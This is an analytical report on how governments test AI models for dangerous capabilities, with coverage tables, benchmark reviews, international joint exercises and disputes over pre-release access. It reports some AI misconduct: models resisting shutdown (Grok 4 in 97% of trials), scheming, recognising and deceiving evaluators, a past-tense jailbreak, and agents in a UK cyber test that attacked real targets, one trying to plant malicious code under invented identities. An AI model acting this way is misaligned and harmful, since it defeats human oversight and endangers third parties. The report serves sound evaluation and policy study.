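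The institute was not necessarily ignoring its ministers, who had ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech but had not objected to studying influence. Its broad remit allowed researchers to continue work they had already begun, as the staff explanation predicts.

### Why the cause remains uncertain

Too many things changed at once to isolate one cause. At the same time as CAISI received a new mandate, Chinese open-weight models improved, American companies renegotiated their agreements and the centre's leadership changed. There is also no way to observe what CAISI would have tested under its old mandate.

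CAISI's stated priorities differ between documents. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting it abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of them mentions a weapon or a dangerous capability. The biology contract does not seem to fit this list, although it is exactly the kind of work called for in Lutnick's statement.

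Funding also limits which priorities get tested. IFP estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Action Plan, more than five times its 2026 funding. A centre with that shortfall has to leave some priorities untested, and outsiders could mistake this for a lack of interest.

Secret testing is a bigger problem. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST, but the centre and its predecessor had published only about five reports on models. A field that seems to have been dropped may still be covered in the unpublished evaluations, and outsiders cannot tell whether those followed the mandate more closely. Published scores also show little of the testing that leads developers to fix weaknesses before release. For example, CEPA reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped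 users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them before the model was released.

The new American cyber test will be even harder to follow. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that classification gives the government some freedom to widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. If officials added biology to the test, a comparison like this one would still record it as cyber only. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* proposes that CAISI publish a separate tier of evaluations alongside the classified ones. Even a yearly list of the fields tested, without scores, would show whether American testing of biology really stopped in 2025.

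## Which dangerous capabilities are left untested?

None of the governments compared here has published a test of whether AI models can help someone build a radiological or nuclear weapon. Only one state-backed laboratory, in Shanghai, has published results on the harm that groups of AI agents could do together, and it left that area out of its latest report. Four of the five governments have published results on cyber offence. The published results on biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control come from UK AISI and the Shanghai laboratory.

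### The coverage table

The table below grades nine capabilities for the US, the UK, the EU, China and Japan. Most of these capabilities also appear in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that calls for tests of cyber and CBRN knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and "unconstrained autonomy". The table adds harm from many interacting agents, because agents that behave safely alone can cause harm together.

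Each cell shows the highest grade that applies:

- Not named: the government's main mandates, laws and frameworks on AI do not mention the capability.
- Named: one of these documents mentions it, or officials plan to test for it.
- Required or funded: the government makes developers test for it, or pays for tests.
- Tested: a government body or state-backed laboratory has published results under the current mandate. The year is that of the latest results.

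A question mark means that secret testing is unknown. It appears wherever a government has published no results on weapons or cyber offence.

| Capability | US | UK | EU | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Tested (2026) | Tested (2026) | Required, funded (?) | Tested (2026) | Tested (2026) |
| Biological weapons | Funded (?) | Tested (2025) | Required, funded (?) | Tested (2025) | Named (?) |
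| Chemical weapons | Funded (?) | Tested (2025) | Required, funded (?) | Tested (2025) | Named (?) |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Named (?) | Not named (?) | Required, funded (?) | Named (?) | Named (?) |
| Harmful manipulation | Not named | Tested (2025) | Required, funded | Tested (2026) | Named |
| Automated AI research | Not named | Tested (2025) | Required, funded | Tested (2026) | Not named |
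| Self-replication | Not named | Tested (2025) | Required, funded | Tested (2026) | Not named |
| Deception and evasion of oversight | Not named | Tested (2026) | Required, funded | Tested (2026) | Named |
| Harm from many interacting agents | Not named | Not named | Named | Tested (2025) | Not named |

Some of these grades are debatable. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes CAISI's national security work as assessing models for "dual-use capabilities in cyber, chemical, and biological domains", but CAISI has published no biological or chemical capability scores under its current mandate. NIST's description omits nuclear risk, which counts as "named" only because of the TRAINS Taskforce.

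The EU's Code of Practice names collusion and conflict between AI systems as tendencies that can lead to systemic risk, but they are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess, so the EU's last cell reads "named" rather than "required".

Adding Australia to the table would add priorities but no published scores.

### Unmet priorities and common gaps

To compare the gaps across governments, let P(g) be the set of capabilities that government *g* names, requires tests for or pays to test. Let T(g) be the set of capabilities for which it has published results.

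- An unmet priority is a capability in P(g) but not in T(g), written P(g) ∖ T(g).
- A common gap is a capability that lies outside every T(g).
- A capability depends on a single evaluator if it lies in exactly one T(g).

The US names four of the nine capabilities as priorities but has published results on only one, cyber offence. The other three are biological weapons, chemical weapons, and radiological and nuclear weapons. Japan has five priorities without published results: the same three, plus manipulation and evasion of oversight. China has one, radiological and nuclear weapons.

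All nine capabilities count as unmet priorities for the EU because the Commission has published no results. This makes the EU look worse than it is, since developers that sign the Code report their results to the AI Office and rarely have to publish them.

The UK has no unmet priorities in the table, but only because the table has no row for crime, which has been a UK priority since 2025 and has few public tests.

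None of the five governments tests for radiological and nuclear weapons capabilities, the only gap they all share. Harm from interacting agents is the only capability that only one evaluator tests. But this result depends on counting the Shanghai AI Laboratory as part of China's official testing, even though it seems to choose its own tests.

Without the Shanghai laboratory, China's only published tests are CAICT's work on attack code. Harm from interacting agents then becomes a second shared gap, and testing for six capabilities depends on UK AISI alone: biological weapons, chemical weapons, manipulation, AI research, self-replication and deception. If UK AISI lost its funding or its access to models, most public government testing for dangers other than hacking would stop. Such a loss could easily happen, since companies briefly interrupted its access in autumn 2026.

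Secret tests could make the gaps smaller. The US Energy Department's laboratories may already know how well the leading models answer questions about nuclear weapons. If so, the US has the knowledge it needs, but other governments and the public still have no evidence to use.

### One row in detail: harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is a useful row to work through because its cells include all four grades.

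The US does not name persuasion as a risk. CAISI's tests of Chinese political narratives measured what a model tends to say, not how well it can change someone's mind. Japan does name it, in J-AISI's guide, which asks companies to check whether a system steers users' decisions. The EU requires developers to assess it and is paying for outside work on it. UK AISI and the Shanghai laboratory have published results on persuasion.

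Manipulation counts as an unmet priority for the EU and Japan but not for the US, because the US never named it as a risk. A government can shorten its list of unmet priorities by naming fewer risks, so the gaps that governments share are usually a better guide to which evaluations are missing worldwide.

Two governments have published test results on manipulation, so it is not a shared gap, and its testing does not depend on one evaluator. But the two sets of tests leave out much of the danger. UK AISI studied people who had agreed to talk to a chatbot, while the Shanghai laboratory's newest persuasion test has models persuade other models, which is cheap but may not predict the effect on people.

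### What the standard benchmarks leave out

Public benchmarks might fill some of these gaps, since companies already run them on every new model. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checks this by comparing benchmark questions with the EU's Code of Practice.

The researchers first reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks these companies used. They chose five that might be relevant to the Code and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total. They left out tests of pure coding and mathematics.

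Next, experts labelled 597 sample questions according to which of 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the Code each question tests. Three AI models labelled the same sample, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts. Its Cohen's kappa (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Gemini then labelled the full set of questions.

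| Capability or propensity in the Code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Cyber offence | 31 |
| CBRN | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Collusion with other AI systems | 0 |

Over 100,000 questions counted as tests of hallucination, a model's tendency to present false information as fact. Most came from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, because the method treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. About 56,000 more tested discriminatory bias, nearly all from one specialised benchmark.

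Prandi and colleagues also sorted the questions by the Code's four specified risks. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, directly test manipulation, persuasion or deception. They classify 88.2% of the questions as bearing on harmful manipulation, but this overstates the coverage because it includes every question on hallucination and bias. Loss of control has 844 questions, but 813 of them are about misalignment with human values, and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

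The zeros cover only six benchmarks, none of them built to measure dangerous capabilities, so they don't show that no test existed in August 2025. The researchers left out SecureBio's biology tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used, and UK AISI published RepliBench, its self-replication test, the same year. The AI labels are also least certain for rare topics. The full set has only 17 CBRN questions, so a sample of 597 would probably contain none, and the high kappa scores are little evidence of how well Gemini recognises them. Even if Gemini missed several times as many questions as it found, the coverage would still be tiny. A company could not use these benchmarks to show that it had assessed the Code's risks.

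### Counting what laws mention

Another kind of coverage study looks at laws and policies instead of tests. The AI Risk Initiative at MIT sorted more than 1,000 documents from the AGORA archive, which includes most enacted and proposed US federal laws on AI since 2020. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that each document gets a score from 1 to 3 on each of 24 types of risk, depending on how fully it discusses that risk. Good coverage requires clear, specific references and several sentences of description.

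This kind of study can help fill in P, the named priorities, far more thoroughly than reading a few mandates, but it cannot fill in T. A bill with a good paragraph on pathogens would score well even if Congress never passed it and nobody tested a model. A short instruction to one agency might score badly and still lead to a test within months, as the White House's instruction on Chinese political narratives did.

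### Tests built since 2025

Researchers have since built tests for every capability that scored zero in *Bench-2-CoP*, except perhaps AI research, which UK AISI and the Shanghai laboratory already covered. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists 40 AI agent safety benchmarks published between 2023 and early 2026. Six are mainly about autonomy and control, and nine are about several agents working together.

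The six evaluations on autonomy and control include RepliBench and tests of sabotage, scheming and resistance to shutdown. In one, researchers ran over 100,000 trials on 13 leading models to see whether the models would interfere with their own shutdown. Grok 4 resisted in 97% of its trials. Another, PropensityBench, has 5,874 scenarios in which a model could choose a dangerous action in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or self-replication.

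Evaluation results can depend heavily on how the test is set up. In one test of scheming, removing one of the tools available to the model cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. A government that ran only one version of the test could conclude either that the model schemes often or that it rarely does.

The tests with several agents have found dangers that a test of one agent would miss. In a simulated social network, agents roughly doubled the share of the population they defrauded when they worked together. Another benchmark, AgentLeak, tracked private information in groups of agents. Checking only the final output missed 41.7% of the violations, because agents also passed private information in messages to each other.

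All 15 of these benchmarks run in sandboxes, which are closed environments that imitate real systems. Nine of them test groups of agents, but none tests how one agent's error could spread through a network of agents in real use. Li and colleagues also found no benchmark for a memory failure that has already caused accidents. When an agent's working memory fills up, software often summarises the earlier text, and the summary can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting".

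Other new tests follow the official risk lists more closely. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) gives agents a series of requests based partly on the EU Code's risks. Models responded less safely to requests involving loss of control than to those involving CBRN or cyber attacks. A dangerous loss-of-control request can look harmless, such as a small change to an approval rule or a monitoring threshold. The researchers suggest that developers have trained their models more heavily to refuse help with weapons and hacking.

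*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) covers self-replication and autonomous weapons, including the risk that military AI escalates a conflict by mistake. Autonomous weapons do not fit any row of the coverage table, and the governments' public model tests do not cover them.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026) partly fills the nuclear gap. It tests CBRN at three levels: recalling facts about hazards, diagnosing a dangerous phenomenon, and designing a procedure. Some of the nuclear questions come from textbooks on reactor physics and blast waves. These questions can measure a model's knowledge of nuclear engineering, but public textbooks leave out the knowledge that would matter most to someone building a weapon. Only a government with nuclear experts and classified information can safely write questions about that knowledge.

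### Missing, shallow and outdated tests

A cell in the coverage table can be marked "tested" even when the test is poor. There are three distinct problems, which need different solutions.

A test is missing if nobody has built it. Judging by the public record, tests are missing for radiological and nuclear weapons and for the spread of errors between agents in real use. Building such tests takes a threat model, experts and often years of work.

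A shallow test covers only the easy part of a dangerous capability. For example, RepliBench and the November framework both test the steps of self-replication separately. A better test would have the model attempt the full sequence in one monitored run.

Test results become outdated as models change. UK AISI's latest public biology scores for general-purpose models cover models released before November 2025, and the Shanghai laboratory's date from July 2025. Models have improved so much in other fields since then that these scores probably understate what current models can do. This is the easiest problem to fix because evaluators can rerun the questions they already have, though they would need harder ones where the best models already score near the top.

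Shallow tests are common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) test for known risks in predetermined ways, 33 look for new forms of a known risk, and only two look for unforeseen behaviour. Most (79%) mainly or only report how often a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish minor harms from severe ones, and 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the line.

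The lack of information on severity is a serious problem for governments. Two models that each fail 2% of a benchmark's questions about dangerous chemistry would get the same score, even if one gave away a fact from a school textbook and the other gave the missing step in making a nerve agent.

Benchmark statistics are often weak too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A small difference between two models' scores may therefore be due to chance.

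The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the most authoritative summary of these problems. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. The report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests done before a model's release do not reliably predict what the model will do afterwards, and gives three reasons for it.

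First, many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to. A model can often answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using a shortcut. Second, a good score may not carry over to real use. In one study, models trained to sound warmer made errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about the same on standard benchmarks. Third, testers can't anticipate everything. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

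Bengio and colleagues add that testing has become harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This affects every row of the table, but it matters most for deception, since a model that is good at deceiving its evaluators may use that capability to get a good result.

### Can companies' own tests fill the gaps?

Companies could test for some of the dangerous capabilities that governments leave out. They have access to all their own models, including internal ones that outsiders may never see, and can retrain them to find out what a determined attacker could do. Many publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers they will test for and how they will respond to the results.

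Bengio and colleagues list the risks covered by 12 company frameworks as of early 2026. The table below compares the frameworks with the published government tests. Cohere's reference to malware counts as cyber offence, and a framework counts under deception if it lists loss of control or misalignment.

| Capability | Company frameworks that list it (of 12) | Governments with published results (of 5) |
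|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 11 | 4 |
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | 2 |
| Radiological or nuclear weapons | 6 | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 6 | 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 3 | 2 |
| Deception and evasion of oversight | 3 | 2 |
| Self-replication | 1 | 2 |
| Harm from many interacting agents | 0 | 1 |

Company frameworks add the most coverage on weapons and AI research. Six companies list all CBRN weapons, including nuclear ones, and six list automated AI research, which the American and Japanese governments do not name. But companies and governments largely have the same gaps. Manipulation, self-replication and groups of agents are among the capabilities both cover least, apart from the work of UK AISI and the Shanghai laboratory.

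The table somewhat understates the companies' work, because some frameworks discuss further risks outside their main lists. It may also overstate that work, because a company can list a risk without testing for it well. The frameworks differ in how often companies test and where they set their thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues found few outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks.

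In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported attempts to get around restrictions, and CAISI has published nothing comparable on this subject for American models.

The main weakness is that companies decide whether their own products are safe enough to sell. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) names this conflict of interest as a key problem, along with getting the information and skills that good tests require. Neither companies nor governments can build every test alone, because companies usually know the most about their models and governments know the most about weapons.

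OpenAI classed the cyber risk of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", its highest level. In the version of its framework that Bengio and colleagues describe, OpenAI has to halt further development at that level until its safeguards meet a standard. OpenAI wrote that standard and judges whether the safeguards meet it. UK AISI's test gave outsiders independent evidence of the models' hacking ability, but nobody has published a similar government test of the models' biological capabilities.

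Independent tests also have limits. AISI argues that the science is too new for outside evaluators to certify that a system is safe, although their tests can push companies to do better. Company testing therefore works best as a second source of evidence. It can fill a gap in what a government knows if the government sees the full results and has experts who can judge them, but most of the gaps remain for the public.

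### Is uneven coverage a useful division of labour?

Not every government needs to test for every dangerous capability. *AI Safety Institutes* suggested in 2024 that countries could divide the work by subject or region, so that each becomes good at particular kinds of test. This would save scarce experts and money, especially for small institutes such as South Korea's.

Dividing evaluations among countries by subject makes most sense where the danger is the same everywhere. A model that can help someone grow a dangerous virus in London can also do so in Tokyo, so one good laboratory study could inform both governments. It makes less sense for manipulation, because people in different countries may respond to different arguments, and a study of British voters is a poor guide to how a chatbot would influence Japanese voters.

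The governments also have to agree on who does what, and at present they mostly don't. Four of the five have published tests of cyber offence, but none has published tests for radiological or nuclear weapons. If they had planned how to divide the work, at least one government would have taken on each subject. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* calls the current mix of national and international efforts a "cacophony". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that separate initiatives can duplicate work and cause confusion about which rules apply.

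Some duplication is worthwhile, however, as the matching British and American estimates of GLM-5.2's lag in cyber capabilities showed. With a single evaluator, a mistake in the test can go unnoticed. At least two evaluators should therefore test for the most severe dangers, preferably with different methods.

A test in one field also can't replace a missing test in another. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks covering misuse, hidden malicious instructions and misalignment, and compared the resulting rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which could easily arise by chance. A model that refuses to help a criminal may still break rules to meet a target. A government can't assume that a model with good cyber safeguards is also safe in biology or will stay under human control.

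Dividing the work among countries also fails if partners never see each other's results. If the US tests AI models for nuclear capabilities but keeps the results secret, Japan is no safer for having left those tests to the US. The Network's joint tests in several languages come closest to a working division so far. Governments have no comparable public arrangement for biological or nuclear weapons, where experts are scarce and a mistake could kill many people.

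## Can one government rely on another's tests?

Governments can rely on each other's tests for cyber offence to some extent, but they have little to rely on for biological, nuclear or loss-of-control risks. Australia's cyber intelligence agency used UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos in April 2026 because UK AISI had the model and published its scores within a week. For most other dangers, at least one condition for relying on a foreign test is missing:

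- The tester had access to the version of the model that matters, and says which safeguards were on.
- Its methods are close enough to the other government's own that the two can compare scores.
- It discloses the results, with enough detail for someone else to judge them.
- The other government trusts the tester to be competent, careful and honest.

### The Network's joint exercises

The Network has worked mostly on making testing methods comparable. Its members held joint testing exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They learned from the early exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

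In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the UK led a joint test of whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists six other participants. The United States is not among them, or among the nine participants listed for the July exercise.

The July exercise was the largest. It dealt with agents, which plan and use tools, and had two parts.

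| | Data leaks and fraud | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Models tested | One open-weight, one closed | Two open-source |
| Tasks | About 1,500, with about 1,200 tools | Two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode |
| What testers varied | Language, type of risk, AI grader | Randomness, attempts, tokens, prompts, tools |

The first part used nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. Agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks, slightly more than in the other languages overall. For some risks, they behaved no more safely in English than in other languages, and for others they behaved less safely. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other.

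In an earlier exercise, which used conversations instead of agent tasks, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, and the agent exercise had little data, so the size of the drop in pass rates is uncertain. But a government should not assume that a model another country found safe in conversation will be safe when it can send emails or move money.

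The members also compared AI graders with human ones. The AI graders were too lenient in most languages because they missed inconsistencies in what an agent did, and they disagreed with each other. The members concluded that AI graders can give a rough indication but cannot yet replace people for this kind of test. A government that receives only the score from a foreign test therefore needs to know whether people or an AI graded it, and which AI if so.

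### Why identical settings are not enough

In the cyber part, testers from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office began with the same settings: ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. Each team then changed different settings to see how the results changed.

One model's accuracy fell as the temperature rose, while the other's hardly changed. Comparing two models at the same temperature setting can therefore be unfair to one of them. The members advised trying several settings on a few tasks first and choosing the best one for each model.

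Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, though UK AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models. Its later work on newer models found large gains from raising the limit to 50 million. If the Network had adopted 2.5 million as a common standard in July 2025, its members would have underestimated newer models' capabilities by 2026.

The testers also found faults in the test software. Between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed involved errors in the virtual machines they were using. The models could still have solved these tasks another way, but the errors may have lowered their scores. A second government that saw only the scores would have attributed all these failures to a lack of hacking skill. It needs the full records of what the models did to catch such errors.

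These are useful lessons about measurement, but no government could have used the results to decide whether a particular model was dangerous. The members identified the models only by letters, and their stated purpose was to improve methods rather than examine capabilities. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) makes the same point about ranking models.

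The 2025 exercises also covered little of the most severe risks. Cyber offence was the only dangerous capability they measured directly. They did not test whether a model could help with a weapon, copy itself or evade oversight. Ten governments can share fraud tasks with little risk, but sharing questions on nerve agents would be dangerous if any one government leaked them.

### What the Network agreed in 2026

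By the end of 2025, the Network had replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". AISI presented the change as a commitment to rigorous, evidence-driven work. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives a more political account of American involvement, saying that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Members can use the same method for different reasons, so the new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay in the Network.

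In February 2026 the members published the points on which they agreed, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

- decide what they want to find out before they begin
- report their methods so that others can repeat the test
- give each evaluation its own description and state how uncertain the result is
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts
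- write the main findings so that people outside the field can understand them
- consider other languages and cultures.

Members left several questions open, including two that matter a great deal for whether one government can rely on another's tests. They had not agreed on what evaluators should share and what they should keep secret, or on whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how what it measures could lead to harm. Without a risk model, a government that receives a score may not know which danger the score relates to.

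By July, members had written papers on three of the open questions. Canada wrote about disclosure, Singapore about testing whole AI systems, and France about priorities when resources are short. None of the papers focused on risk models or on how flexible a common report template should be, which were also open questions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also finished its first guidance document in July, *Best Practice*, which explains how to run existing tests that a machine can mark. It does not name any capability that members should test, and it mentions cyber misuse only as an example of why someone might run an evaluation.

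The document also excludes most of the tests that governments use for severe risks: agent tasks, uplift studies, safeguard tests, propensity tests and assessments that need an expert in the field. It doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results. Two governments could follow it fully and still not test for any of the same dangerous capabilities.

Its practical advice would still help a government judge a foreign test. Evaluators should score every model by the same criteria, even if they use different prompts to get the best performance from each. They should keep full logs and record the model version, the settings, the safeguards and the company that hosted the model. The host matters because different hosts can run the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance by compressing it to save money. Two governments that tested GLM-5.2 may therefore have tested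 copies that perform differently.

The US heavily influenced the process that produced the guidance. The guidance builds on a NIST draft and refers readers to a joint British and American paper on reading test logs. The members plan to cover agents next, which would bring the guidance closer to the tests that UK AISI and CAISI run on the most capable models.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes have gone further than the rest of the Network by testing a named model together and publishing the scores. Their July 2026 assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 covered only cyber offence and used ExploitBench and "The Last Ones".

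NIST reported that GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, but an assessment published the same month by CAISI, which is part of NIST, had given it 21%. The difference doesn't change the conclusion that GLM-5.2 was well behind the leading American models. But it shows that even one institute's scores for the same model can vary by a few points, so governments should not read much into a gap of that size between two countries' results.

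Few repetitions cause a bigger problem. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the most reliable closed models. Suppose that its true success rate is 10%. A second institute that ran the same test ten times would see no success at all with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

In about a third of cases, then, one government would report that the model could complete the attack and the other would report that it could not, even though both had done the same work correctly. Joint testing reduces this problem because the institutes can combine their runs or at least see each other's.

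The assessment of Kimi K3 met all the conditions for reliance, within a narrow field. Both institutes worked on the same model, agreed on the method and endorsed the result. They stated that they had switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison. Other governments can use the findings, though the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

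Neither government controlled access to this model, because its developer is Chinese. With American models, the US government can decide what its partner is allowed to see.

### The dispute over early access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, but UK AISI had not received it. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described this as the first time the institute had missed testing an Anthropic model before release. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them.

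Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, collected the responses:

- A senior US official told *Politico* that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security.
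- A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.
- Anthropic declined to comment on the request. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it had said that it was working with the US government to extend access to more American and foreign partners "as quickly as possible".
- OpenAI also declined to comment.

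The security argument is reasonable for a model that is very good at hacking. If the model can find flaws in American government networks, officials will want to fix them before more people have access to it, even in an allied government. The claim that this was always the policy is harder to accept. UK AISI had tested many American models before release, and in 2024 it tested two of them alongside its American counterpart rather than after it.

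UK AISI could still test publicly released models like any other customer, but later, and with safeguards that might hide what the models could do. It could not test Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had not released it to the public. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called the September request the second blow to the institute that month.

On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the reversal, and that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of President Trump and the two companies had not responded to requests for comment, according to a Reuters story in *The Straits Times*, *US reverses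 course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The two newspaper reports were seventeen days apart, but UK AISI had no access to Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5.1, for nearly six weeks, from its release until the reversal.

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, days before its release, which supports the report that early access is back, at least for OpenAI. The institute has not published such a result for another company's newest model on the same network. It says only that it expects to test models from other laboratories.

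The reversal did not give Britain a right to access the models, and the companies have shown that they will withhold a model when the US government asks. A government that relies on British tests therefore also relies on American permission. Japan and Australia have their own agreements with developers, but if the White House can interrupt access for a close ally with the best-funded institute, it can probably interrupt theirs.

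### Who could examine Mythos?

The successive versions of Mythos show how quickly access can change.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Access outside the US |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | UK AISI tested it and published the results |
| Mythos 5 | June | UK AISI tested it, but US export controls temporarily shut out foreign users |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | None at launch |

The June controls came from the US government, not the companies. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of a Commerce Department directive. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that the government now had to approve which partners received the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's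 sources disputed this.

These powers could clash with the European Commission's power to demand access under the AI Act. If American controls applied to the same model, the Commission could order the company to provide access while the US government ordered it not to. Neither side has yet had to resolve such a case in public.

Anthropic also published some of the British findings itself, by including UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5 in the system card, the document it releases with a new model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that some of the card's headline results depend on private test methods, very large computing budgets or versions of the model that the public cannot use. Simula noted that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google on some points. Even so,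 the Norwegian government cannot repeat such tests, so it has to trust both the tester and the company that chose which results to publish.

### Secret results

A government can also have full access to a model and share none of its test results. The classified cyber test that President Trump ordered in June 2026 will probably produce the best American evidence on models' hacking abilities, but most countries will never see that evidence. According to Fortune (2026), the White House plans to share even the test's framework with only a select group of companies.

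This secrecy makes a simple verdict hard to use. Suppose the US government tells the Japanese government that a new model falls below the US threshold. Unless Japanese officials know how high the threshold is, which tasks the model attempted and how much computing power it had, they cannot tell whether the model is safe enough for Japan. The threshold also reflects American concerns, and a model too weak to endanger the NSA's networks could still break into the computer systems of a small country's hospitals.

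Allies with established intelligence links can exchange secret results privately, and may already do so. But the Network also includes Kenya and Singapore, and it has announced no channel for sharing secret results. Secrecy is reasonable for biology and nuclear weapons tests because the questions could help an attacker. A government could still disclose the field it tested, the version of the model and how far the model was from the threshold without revealing the questions.

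### Can developers trust the testers?

Developers also need to trust the institute, because they will not hand over their most dangerous models if they doubt its precautions. UK AISI damaged that trust in the summer of 2026, when models in one of its cyber tests attacked real targets.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* gives the details. Researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. That person rejected the code, and investigators found no harm in the real world. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber safeguards.

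Anthropic said that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed to the incident, and it paused some external cyber evaluations. The incident may have made Anthropic less willing to send UK AISI its next model, although the American official who explained the September request gave a different reason. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that UK AISI disclosed the incident itself and changed its procedures. Other governments have more reason to trust an institute that reports its own accidents than one that never mentions any.

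A tester's interests also affect whether other governments trust its results. CAISI has a mandate to compare American models with those of "adversaries", so a third country might suspect it of making Chinese models look worse. UK AISI's similar estimate of how far GLM-5.2 lags in cyber offence is therefore useful. Britain is not neutral between the United States and China, but its institute used its own tasks and sells no competing product.

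### Shared software and suppliers

Countries already share testing software more easily than test results. UK AISI's Inspect is a free program that sends questions to models, handles errors and logs each run, and it comes with many public benchmarks. The Network recommends Inspect, along with Singapore's Moonshot, because standard software reduces mistakes and makes a test easier for others to repeat. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Inspect in its own risk assessments, even though China is outside the Network.

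If British and Chinese testers use the same program, such as Inspect, a British researcher can read a Chinese test log and check how the test was set up. But two laboratories that both use Inspect can still choose different questions and measure completely different things.

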